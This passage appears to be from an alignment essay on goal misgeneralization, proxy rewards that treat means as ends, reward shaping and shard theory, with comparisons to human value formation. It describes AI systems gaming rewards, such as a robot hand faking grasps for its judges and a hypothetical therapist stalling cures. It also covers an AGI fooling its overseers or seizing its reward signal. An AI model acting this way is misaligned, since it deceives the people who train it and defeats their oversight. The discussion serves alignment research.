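The first premise is fairly safe to assume, although designers seldom know exactly what they want. The second is ambiguous, because the AGI may value the signature either as a forecast of reward or for its own sake. The AGI could do damage either way, but a mistaken forecast does damage only until experience corrects it.

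### What an agent learns when the cue never fails

The classic experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run from the left of each level, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put coins in random places, the agent generally ran past them to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations even though its training rewarded the right behaviour.

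An agent that runs right will bump into many coins by accident, so its score can overstate how much it seeks them. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, which suggests it was hardly seeking the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's critic gave much higher value estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference when the coin was absent. This looks a lot like cue-value transfer, because the place that always went with the reward had gained the value and the coin itself had gained almost none.

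But the agent's behaviour did not match its critic. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall at the end of the level, yet when the group made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. In this type of algorithm, the critic helps train the actor but plays no part in choosing moves after training. A brain-like AGI would use its value estimates to compare plans, so it would probably act more consistently with them. What the critic learned is therefore more relevant to such a system than how the agent behaved.

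In another of the group's games, the agent comes closer to valuing a means. It collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the group reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. The corner of the screen displayed the keys it already held, and occasionally the agent got distracted by these and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them, rather like the raccoon with its coins.

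These agents had all stopped learning before they were tested. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, and a learner that kept reaching the end of levels without reward would soon lower its estimate of the end's value. So CoinRun is good evidence about which values a learner brings into a new situation, but almost none about how long it would keep them.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to the question of persistence. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then gave most of them a second round of training with a different object. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together. In about 90% of new pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often.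 Features that had earned reward in the first round kept some of their value after the second, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two training objects did share a feature, the agent learned much less about whatever was new in the second, which resembles blocking in animals. Brown and Young took their model of the process partly from Robert Rescorla's work on animal learning.

This persistence is weaker evidence than it may seem that the agent valued the first object as an end in itself. The object did not appear during the second round in these runs, so the agent could not learn that it had become worthless. A tone that once predicted reward likewise keeps its value if it is never played again. The experiments also used only one kind of network, only mazes, and one training run per sequence of goals.

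A recent experiment with language models produced a more extreme failure, but the experimenters had built it in. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to answer at random as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but when the same questions were labelled B, it fell from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer them, but the training had made it respond as Alice nearly every time. No cue gained value here in the sense that matters for a rat or a brain-like AGI. The experiment does show that reward can select a way of behaving for how it does in training, regardless of what else comes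 with it.

### How often the cue has to fail

If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that wants the coin earns the same reward as one that wants to reach the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. More training on such levels can't resolve the ambiguity, so which goal the agent learns depends on which feature it picks up more easily.

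It is hard to predict which feature of a goal an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to find a yellow line in a maze from images, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young also trained neural networks to find objects in mazes from images, but found that shape generally mattered more.

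Designers can do better by making the cue sometimes fail to predict reward during training. In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere.

The share of training levels that must distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal varies a good deal between games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used three maze games and varied how often the two goals required different behaviour. With standard training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals in two of the games, and about 1% in the third.

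They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per level and the cue fails in one level out of 200. An agent that follows the cue everywhere then loses at most 0.005 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can end with an agent that follows the cue everywhere. The proof shows that this failure can happen, but which agent training finds depends on the learner.

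Their remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that picks levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned. An agent that follows the cue has high regret exactly where the cue fails, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent changes. In theory, this closes the gap on every level the adversary can choose. In practice, the best version worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it used an exact calculation of regret. With a cruder estimate, one version did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.

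All of this requires that the designers can produce situations in which the cue fails, and that the reward is right in those situations. For many cues that's easy. Most drugs that look promising in the laboratory fail in trials, so an AGI trained on real drug development would have plenty of chances to learn that a good laboratory result is not the same as a working medicine. The statisticians' signature is much harder. During training the AGI is too weak to fool the statisticians, so their signature is an excellent guide. It stops being one when the AGI becomes persuasive enough to fool them. The new condition in the third premise is then the AGI's own ability, which the designers could not have included in training before the AGI had it.

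### How much harm a valued means can do

The CoinRun agent misses some coins, which is a fairly mild failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization could be far more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an agent that pursues a means to the right end can do the worst thing possible, even though the means is useful.

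They start with a true reward function r, which expresses what people want as an end, and the value V\* that each situation has for an agent acting in the best way. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and starting point, it is a blend of them:

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V\*

The degree of conflation is a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 0.1, the proxy is 90% reward and 10% value.

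The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where its reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 0.01 probability of reaching an instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to a terminal state, which gives a reward of 20 and returns it to the common state. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental state a proxy reward of 1 because it leads to the terminal state's reward.

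| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Value for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |

(Only differences in value matter here, so the table sets the value of the common state to zero.)

The intended policy is to keep moving. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the others, and earns a true reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The proxy reward for the same round is 21, or about 0.21 per step. But an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns a proxy reward of 1 on every step, nearly five times as much. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to go to the instrumental state and stay there forever, which yields a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible for any policy.

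A proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a degree of conflation of about 10%, but anything above 0.198, which corresponds to about 6%, is enough to make the agent stop there. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, however small the degree of conflation, the policy that is best under the proxy earns −1 if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

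Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and it has high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. The example depends heavily on the first condition. If the agent had an even chance of leaving the common state at each step, a round would take four steps and earn 5.25 per step by the proxy, so the agent would not stand still for a reward of 1. With these rewards, the agent stops at the instrumental state only if its chance of leaving the common state is below about 5%. The theorem covers the three-state example, and they leave a general one to future work.

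They do give a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on reward functions learned partly from people's choices between clips of play. The agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. The learned function rewarded being at the top because it was a good sign, and the agent could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of this kind only when they had stopped collecting human judgements. While people kept judging new clips, they could correct the reward function.

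The mistake comes from assuming that people who compare two clips of behavior judge only the reward within each clip, as the standard method does. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste better, or may dislike it and care about their health. Likewise, a person who compares two clips of a game tends to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if neither clip contains any reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same starting point, and people judge them by reward plus the value of the final position, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. In the example, the instrumental state would then get a proxy reward of 18.6, and the agent would certainly stay. Longer clips give some mixture of reward and value. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, describes a method that estimates reward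 and value separately from the same choices, though the 2025 paper warns that separating them perfectly may be too difficult.

The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin treatment by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer. An AI with a reward function learned from professionals' sessions might get reward for those short successes. A cured patient leaves, so the AI would get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The company would notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on some other step of the treatment.

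This result is about reward functions, which are different from a brain-like AGI's learned values. If the values in the table's last column are used as rewards, the agent stays at the instrumental state, but a planner that uses them as values moves on, because staying has a value of 18.6 and moving on has a value of 19.8. If the planner stayed by mistake, it would lose 1 unit of reward at every step, and temporal-difference learning would lower the state's value, but no comparable process corrects a reward function.

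So the result applies to a brain-like AGI in two ways. The programmers might put a means to an end into the reward function, either by writing an innate drive for something merely useful or by learning the function from people's choices. This seems quite likely, since a reward that comes only at the end of a long task is very hard to learn from. The system might also treat its own learned values as if they were rewards, either because its steering subsystem never overrode the learned estimate or because a value stopped updating. (A system that updates from reward forever runs the opposite risk of specification gaming.) The animal evidence only modestly supports this second route, because even sign-trackers lose interest in a lever that no longer brings food.

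### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Programmers can safely reward progress, but a poorly designed reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in slides on a paper about this problem. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns it 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every move forward. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever.

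The paper is *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), by Ng, Harada and Russell. Their solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward changes in it. For a move from s to s′, the designer adds this to the ordinary reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with every move forward, it also falls by 3 with every move back. With no discounting, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2 per trip, as it did before the designer added any bonuses. The bonuses cancel in general because the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole discounted future, they add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any other kind of added reward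 can change the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

In the three-state example, suppose the designers add changes in value to the true reward. The agent gets an extra 18.6 for reaching the instrumental state and 1.2 for moving on, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state, so the additions sum to zero. If it stays at the instrumental state, its value doesn't change, so it gets no bonus and still loses 1 per step. The designers have given a large reward for reaching a means without giving the agent a reason to stay there.

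The surprise term from temporal-difference learning, r + γV(new) − V(previous), has this same form. It is the true reward plus a shaping bonus whose potential is the learned value. In the worked example with the tone, the surprise on the third trial was 0.75 at the tone and 0.25 at the food. Together they make 1, exactly the worth of the food. On the first trial the figures were 0 and 1. Learning moved the surprise from the food to the tone without adding anything to the total. (The theorem assumes a fixed potential, and a learner's values keep changing, so across many trials the cancellation is exact only once they settle.)

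A conditioned reinforcer therefore doesn't have to distort what an agent pursues. Suppose the tone's value has reached 0.875, and a rat finds a lever that produces the tone but never any food. The first press brings a surprise of +0.875 at the tone and −0.875 when the food fails to come. In the simplest learner, only the positive surprise changes the value of pressing, so the rat presses more, although the lever is useless. But each time the food fails to come, the tone's value also halves. The next two presses bring positive surprises of at most 0.438 and 0.219, and the total over all presses can't exceed 1.75. Such a learner may start a useless habit because of a conditioned reinforcer, but the reinforcer can't sustain it.

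A learner could lose this protection in at least two ways. It might register good surprises more fully than bad ones. It would then be like the bicycle rider who gets a bonus for going forward and no penalty for going back. Or its behaviour might depend directly on how much value a cue has, as the pigeon's pecking did, rather than on whether things are getting better or worse.

A third difficulty, at least for artificial agents, is approximation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies reward functions learned from people who judge how good each action was compared with the best available. A function that captures this exactly is equivalent to the true reward plus a change in value, so the best policies stay the best. But Marklund and colleagues report that agents did poorly in a set of test environments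 when the learned function was only approximately right. The bonuses for changes in value have to cancel out, and they fail to do so when an agent can collect small errors repeatedly.

### Failure by whose standard?

People like sweetness, which for most of human history was a good sign of ripe, energy-rich food. A diet drink now provides the sweetness without the energy, and a bag of sweets provides more energy than most people need. This is a popular example of an agent pursuing a proxy, but whether it is a failure depends on who is judging.

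Evolution selects for leaving descendants. Langosco and colleagues point out that people care about things like food and love more than about having as many children as possible. They use this to illustrate how a learner can end up with goals other than the one that shaped it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a goal of self-persistence, which operates across generations, and the many goals that serve it within a lifetime, such as keeping the right temperature.

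The comparison fits cue-value transfer less well than people often assume. Liking sweetness is largely innate, so it belongs to the reward function, whereas a liking for a particular bakery or brand of cola is learned. If evolution went wrong with sweetness, it did so by putting a means into the reward function, which is the error Marklund and colleagues study.

It may not have been much of a mistake, either. An animal that was rewarded only for each surviving grandchild would learn almost nothing about what to eat. Langosco and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and others that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. A taste for sweetness probably served human ancestors well for a long time, and became a problem when food companies learned to produce sweetness cheaply.

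The drinker may judge the same drink by a different standard. Someone who enjoys diet cola and wants to avoid sugar gets what they want, although by evolution's standard they are pursuing a cue without the calories it once predicted. Someone with diabetes who can't stop eating sweets, and wishes they could, is failing by their own standard. Few people would feel they had gone wrong if they learned that their tastes no longer maximise their number of descendants. Similarly, an AGI that valued signatures for their own sake need not see anything wrong with that, even if it fully understood how its training had produced the preference.

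The alignment argument has to use the programmers' standard, because they and other people will have to live with what the AGI does. Unlike evolution, programmers have intentions, and can notice a problem and change the reward function. But the reward function they write may not match what they intend. Suppose the medicine-finding AGI came to value patients getting better, because in training that usually went with a successful trial. It might then give up some reward by abandoning a drug that was certain to pass its trial but left patients feeling worse. Measured against the reward function, that is the same kind of failure as running past the coin, but the programmers would probably be very pleased with it.

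## The argument that human values form the same way

An AGI that came to care about patients because their recovery usually accompanied its reward would have gained a good motive by accident. John Stuart Mill thought people gain some of their best motives in a similar way. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he observed that people first want money only for what it buys. Some later want it for itself, and their wish to own it can keep growing while their wish to spend it fades. Mill thought the desire for virtue develops the same way. People first behave well because it brings pleasure or keeps them out of trouble, and some come to want to be good regardless of the consequences.

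Mill saw that this process can also produce people who do others a lot of damage because they love money, power or fame for its own sake. He thought the love of virtue benefits others, so he wanted society to cultivate it as strongly as possible and to tolerate the other loves only up to the point where they did more harm than good.

The psychologist Gordon Allport called this change "functional autonomy" in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). His examples include a former sailor who still longs for the sea, although he no longer needs it to earn a living, and a good craftsman who can't bring himself to do sloppy work, even when nobody will pay or praise him for doing better. Allport thought such motives have only a historical link with the needs they once served, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed.

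Critics objected that the term "functional autonomy" describes a motive that outlives its purpose but doesn't explain what changed in the person, or why most means never become ends. Most children who ride a bus to school, for example, never come to value the ride itself. It is also hard to rule out a reward that nobody has noticed. The sailor may miss the company on board, and the craftsman may be avoiding shame. David McClelland suggested in 1942 that functional autonomy might just be slow extinction, with the motive fading too gradually for anyone to see.

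Rigoli's more recent account, in *The psychology of ultimate values* (2021), at least supplies a mechanism. He proposes that the brain looks for a general aim that brings innate rewards in many situations, then follows that aim everywhere because doing so is easier than working out what is best each time. His example is Alexander the Great choosing between three ways of life. The table gives the action each life calls for and the chance that the action brings an innate reward, such as his soldiers' admiration.

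| Where Alexander is | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | charge, 0.9 | flee, 0.2 | flee, 0.2 |
| Palace | rouse the nobles, 0.4 | talk to philosophers, 0.4 | drink, 0.6 |
| Public square | parade, 0.9 | talk to philosophers, 0.5 | court women, 0.3 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The averages assume that Alexander spends equal time in each place. Conquest has the higher average, so he then pursues it even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli says that conquest is now an end in itself for Alexander, who is unaware that its value depends on anything else.

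Suppose, using the same figures, that the soldiers stop admiring Alexander's charges and the chance of reward on the battlefield drops from 0.9 to 0. The average for conquest falls to 0.43, which is still the highest. Anyone who watched only his battles would see him charging without reward and might well call the motive autonomous, although the parades would be sustaining it. If the parades stopped being rewarding too, the average would fall to 0.13, and another way of life would have the highest average in a fresh comparison. Whether conquest is really an end depends on when people make a fresh comparison, which Rigoli doesn't specify.

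### Juice and friendship

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI safety researchers, proposed shard theory, which applies the idea to a learner roughly like the one Byrnes describes. A shard is an influence on decisions that activates in particular contexts because of what was rewarding in similar contexts before.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The sweetness triggers an innate reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to it, which at first may be just grabbing a pouch in front of the baby's face. Later the baby learns to turn towards a pouch it saw a moment ago, and to work out where else one might be. By then the baby has a juice shard, which favours plans that the baby expects to lead to juice. Pope and Turner describe several shards as bidding for and against a plan. Someone might have one shard that favours going into a sweet shop and a health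 shard that favours walking past it.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then working, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers an innate reward. Credit for the reward goes to the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and over time a friendship shard forms.

In both examples, the person comes to value something in their model of the world. The baby wants juice and the adult wants the friend's company, but neither necessarily wants reward. This is why shard theorists are fairly relaxed about the process that went wrong in CoinRun. But the friend's smile is ambiguous in the same way as the coin. Credit could go to the friend's happiness, to being liked, or to telling jokes, so the same smiles may teach one person to be a true friend and another to be a flatterer.

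The argument starts from the claim that genes can't refer to concepts a person learns during life, so innate reward must respond to cruder things, such as sweetness or a smile. Reinforcement builds values around the learned concepts that came before those rewards, which leads some people to care about each other. A similar process could produce an AI that cares about people.

### What genes can point to

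Turner defends the claim about genes in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. A designer who wants an AI to value trees can't write a rule before training that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it accordingly, because the designer doesn't yet know which part of the network will come to represent trees, or how. Turner argues that for the same reason, if the cortex starts out more or less random, genes can't hardwire a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about dying, cheating on a partner, or a person of higher status.

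Genes do have access to the senses. They could wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the eye, whose location is predictable, and connect the detector to reward. If a learned concept, such as that of a person, always formed in about the same place in the brain, genes might also wire a circuit to that place. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised quite differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept in them, yet blind people care about others too.

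That is a good argument against genes locating a concept by a fixed address, but they might locate it another way. Genes could specify a few examples of the concept, and the brain could search for whatever responds most strongly to them. Byrnes's Thought Assessors could do this for threats, using innate reactions to real threats as the examples. In a blind person, voices and touch could train a similar predictor of other people. One critic of Turner's essay also notes that merely thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates old fear circuits, which suggests that learned concepts and innate reactions are connected from the start.

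Turner accepts that genes may have more access than the essay allows, but knows of no evidence that they can meaningfully access abstract concepts. The essay's estimate of the chance that genes can access several interesting abstract concepts rose from 4% to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, then fell to 3%. These numbers are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on what counts as access. If a trained predictor counts, genes have plenty of access in the brain Byrnes describes.

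The first premise is probably right in the narrow sense that genes can't specify the location of a learned concept in advance, but innate reward needn't be crude. Turner calls the innate machinery simple only by comparison with circuits such as a hardwired detector of high status, and compares it to the code for a machine-learning experiment, which is simpler than the network it trains. Such code can still be long and easy to get wrong. Many simple signals, each training its own predictor, could also guide learning quite precisely. A reply to *The heritability of human values*, which criticises shard theory on the grounds of behaviour genetics, adds that the innate reward function changes as people develop, for example when sex drive rises at puberty.

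The human example is more encouraging for AI the cruder our innate reward is. If sweetness, warmth and a few smiles are enough to produce kindness, designers may not need to get the reward function exactly right, but they will have to reproduce or replace dozens of finely adjusted social signals if kindness depends on them.

### Does reinforcement do most of the work?

Shard theory's claim that values depend on context is better supported. People who are generous to friends can be ruthless at work, and someone who has decided to drink less may forget that decision in a bar. The bidding also has a rough counterpart in animals. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, different brain regions promote different behaviours, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum selects the strongest. This supports the claim that behaviours compete for control. It gives little support to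 the claim about learning, because a lamprey doesn't need a long history of rewards to want to flee.

Conditioning is only one of the ways people learn. A dieter who reaches for juice may stop because they remember the diet, then drink it after all because they have read that strict diets are bad for mental health. Neither thought needs to have been rewarded before in a similar situation. People also learn a great deal by imitating others and listening to what they say, and much of what goes into their long-term plans probably comes from these sources.

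Shard theorists can answer that a concern for health is another shard, one that favors longer-term outcomes. That explains how the dieter can resist the juice, but not where the concern came from. Someone might give up meat after reading a single book about farming, having never been rewarded for avoiding it. The most natural explanation is that they already disliked cruelty and learned from the book that eating meat involved it. Reinforcement may have produced the dislike of cruelty, but reasoning extended it to meat. A theory of human values needs to include both processes, and an AI with similar early values could reason its way to quite different later ones.

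Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a much larger role. In his view, human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which children learn by predicting what people around them will say and do, much as a language model learns from text. Because adults talk about honesty and goodness together, the two concepts end up close together in the child's model of the world. Praise and blame then attach reward to "good", and some of that reward carries over to nearby concepts such as honesty.

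In the juice example, a value forms after a reward, around whatever preceded it. In Millidge's account, a child instead learns a ready-made concept first and becomes attached to it later, so the culture largely determines what there is to value. He thinks this matters most when people are fed, warm and safe, because their strongest innate rewards then give them little guidance and they rely on their culture to decide what they should do.

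The account explains some things that the juice example leaves out. For example, people's views on unrelated political questions tend to go together, perhaps because they have heard one side defend the whole set so often that approval of one view spreads to the rest. But association alone seems to have a fairly weak effect, since evaluative conditioning produces only mild liking. A lifetime in one culture provides far more exposure, but researchers can rarely vary that in an experiment.

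Byrnes objects to Millidge's emphasis on words, since people have no trouble valuing one meaning of a word and not another. He also rejects the idea that innate reward fades once someone is comfortable. A well-fed person still wants to impress friends, and he considers this as much an innate drive as eating when hungry. Millidge replies that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts more generally. He agrees that status remains rewarding but doubts that it directly explains most of what people do. Their remaining disagreement is mostly one of degree, and either view could explain an example Byrnes gives from his own life. He thinks that social drives and his own experiences led him to believe in acting with integrity, and that he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is certain nobody would find out.

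### Goals that people set themselves

A more radical alternative is that people don't pursue reward at all in the usual sense. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does. An animal only has sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. They suggest that people carry a set of goals, each a desired level of something, such as food, money or professional standing, and that value is progress towards them:

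reward = previous distance from the goals − new distance from the goals

Suppose a student is 3 units short of the friendships she wants and 4 units short of the career she wants. If these gaps combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, her distance from her goals is √(3² + 4²) = 5. An evening of study that closes the career gap by 1 reduces that distance to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. An evening with friends that closes the friendship gap by 1 reduces it to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. She therefore studies, but once friendship is the larger gap, an evening with friends will bring more reward than an evening of study.

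This rule has the same form as the shaping bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, with negative distance as the potential, so the student can't gain by repeatedly making progress and undoing it. But shaping also included an ordinary reward that determined what the agent should ultimately pursue. Here the goals have to do that, so what the student should ultimately pursue depends on where the goals come from.

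Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that people do work towards such targets. In one of their experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended about equally on how unbalanced the zoo was and on what was on offer, and activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance. But the payment rule gave people a reason to keep the numbers balanced, so the experiment can't show that they set such targets for themselves. A study of New York taxi drivers found that they seemed to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, which would be better evidence, but the economist Henry Farber later found in much larger records that drivers mostly work longer when they can earn more.

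Juechems and Summerfield also admit that they don't know how people come to have goals such as climbing a mountain or becoming a lawyer. Friends and advertising may suggest some of them, and others may begin as means to simpler ends. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that acquiring a new final goal looks like learning, and learning needs something to aim at, which the goal was supposed to provide. If the answer is that innate needs lead to simple goals, and simple goals to more complex ones, the theory has returned to Mill's idea that means become ends. They may well be right about how people pursue goals they already have, but that doesn't compete with shard theory's explanation of how people acquire those goals.

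### An agent that works out what drives its reward

Shard theory predicts that a learner will usually care about things like juice and friends without particularly wanting reward itself, which would be very good news for AI safety. Seth Herd, who spent more than two decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, thinks this is true only of simple learners. An agent that predicts the consequences of its plans and reflects on what makes some of them rewarding may notice that they have reward in common. It could then aim at reward directly, taking control of the signal if necessary.

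People are the obvious counterexample, since some sacrifice themselves for others and many say they would refuse Nozick's Experience Machine. Herd answers that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. Someone who imagines entering the machine also imagines their family's grief, and that thought is vivid and unpleasant enough to outweigh years of predicted bliss. He expects more capable agents to estimate their future reward more accurately and pursue it more strictly. But some very intelligent people knowingly give up pleasure for something they care about more, and they don't seem to be misjudging how much reward they would get.

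The disagreement is about how an agent evaluates a plan it has never tried. Suppose the plan is to seize the reward signal. If a brain-like AGI's critic has learned only from ordinary experience, it may assign the plan little value, just as the thought of cocaine leaves Byrnes mostly unmoved. A more accurate critic might predict the enormous reward, and the planner would then favour the plan. Greater ability could therefore remove the protection that people have. The agent's existing values might still lead it to reject a plan that would replace them, but nobody has shown that this would happen reliably in a system that keeps improving its forecasts.

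De Font-Reaulx offers another solution. He compares reward signals to the light that reaches the eye, which the brain uses as evidence of how far away an object is. Reward signals, he argues, are likewise evidence of a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and the agent aims at basic value rather than at reward. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted anything. An agent that aims at basic value would treat a reward it had manufactured as misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, so it would have no reason to manufacture one.

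De Font-Reaulx shows that, under standard assumptions, temporal-difference learning still reaches the right values when reward is only noisy evidence of basic value, provided it is correct on average. Learning would go wrong if, for example, basic value were healthy eating but the reward signal responded to sugar. The agent would also need some way to tell that the signal was misleading. If two guesses about basic value predict the same rewards, no amount of reward can show which is right, and the agent faces the same problem as the learner in CoinRun. Basic value also doesn't have to be anything good. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man who optimises for holiness, whether or not holiness exists. An AGI might refuse to tamper with its reward because it was devoted to something equally remote from human welfare.

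### From people to machines

The last step in the argument is the claim that a process similar to the one that gives people their values could produce an AI that cares about people. Shard theorists point out that humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, and that many humans come to care about others. If a theory of alignment implied that learning from reward could never produce such care, the theory would be wrong.

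It seems right that a learning process can lead someone to value friends, since a newborn has no concept of a friend and years later may give up a great deal for one. But this doesn't show how likely a different kind of learner would be to do the same. Although there are billions of people, they all have versions of the same brain and the same innate drives. Even among people the result isn't guaranteed, since some grow up callous while their siblings do not.

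Other animals suggest what happens when the innate drives change. A dog's brain has most of the same parts as a human brain and learns from reward in much the same way. If a family raised a puppy and a child together and treated them the same way, the two would still end up valuing very different things. This is partly because they can understand different things, but it must also be because they find different things rewarding. A brain-like AGI's reward function might be further from a person's than a dog's is. Turner notes that people will get very few tries compared with evolution's many, although people can plan ahead and evolution was "dumb".

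The AGI might also lack a body that produces hunger, pain and fatigue, which train many human values and give people an early reason to depend on others. A child can't survive without adults for years, and in that time learns that a parent's face usually means help. Designers could imitate some of this with a simulated body and a long childhood, but they would be under commercial pressure to skip the childhood, since a company that can copy a trained system or run it at high speed has little reason to wait fifteen years. Rigoli predicts that people who face similar physical, technological and social conditions will develop similar ultimate values. If he is right, an AGI that grew up under very different conditions would probably develop different ones, even with the same innate drives.

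Power is the hardest difference to remove. People learn to cooperate among others who are about as strong and clever as they are and who punish cheats. They are also good at judging character, probably because their ancestors constantly judged each other, and even clever people who don't really care about others often give themselves away. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems in this way.

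Defenders of shard theory reply that designers have a far greater advantage over an AI than any parent has over a child, because they decide what to reward and can reinforce cooperation directly. On this view, the learner's reward matters whether or not it comes from an equal. This reply is fair as long as the designers can tell cooperation from a good imitation of it. In one well-known case, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts, and the hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The trainers could fix the problem once they saw it. A child who tries something similar usually faces a parent who knows more, and grows up before that changes. An AGI, like the one with the statisticians, might outgrow its judges while its values were still forming, and from then on its designers would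 be rewarding whatever looked like kindness to them.

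## Whether friendship and curiosity are learned from other rewards

A child must learn to love a particular friend or branch of mathematics, but it is less clear what rewards the child starts with. Under the transfer hypothesis, newborns find only a few basic things rewarding, such as food, warmth and relief from pain, and they come to feel affection and curiosity toward whatever predicts those rewards. Under the separate-drives hypothesis, company and discovery are rewarding from the start, and learning only determines which people and subjects a person becomes attached to.

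Cue-value transfer plays a part in both friendship and curiosity, but there is disagreement over how much of each it explains. If friendship needs a drive of its own, an AGI without that drive would probably value people only as far as they were useful.

### Harlow's two mothers

For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists applied the transfer hypothesis to love, and thought an infant loves its mother because she keeps appearing just before the milk. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, accepted that a mother would become a conditioned reinforcer this way, but doubted that this could explain love. Cues for food stop being reinforcing fairly quickly when the food stops, but people still love their mothers long after learning to feed themselves.

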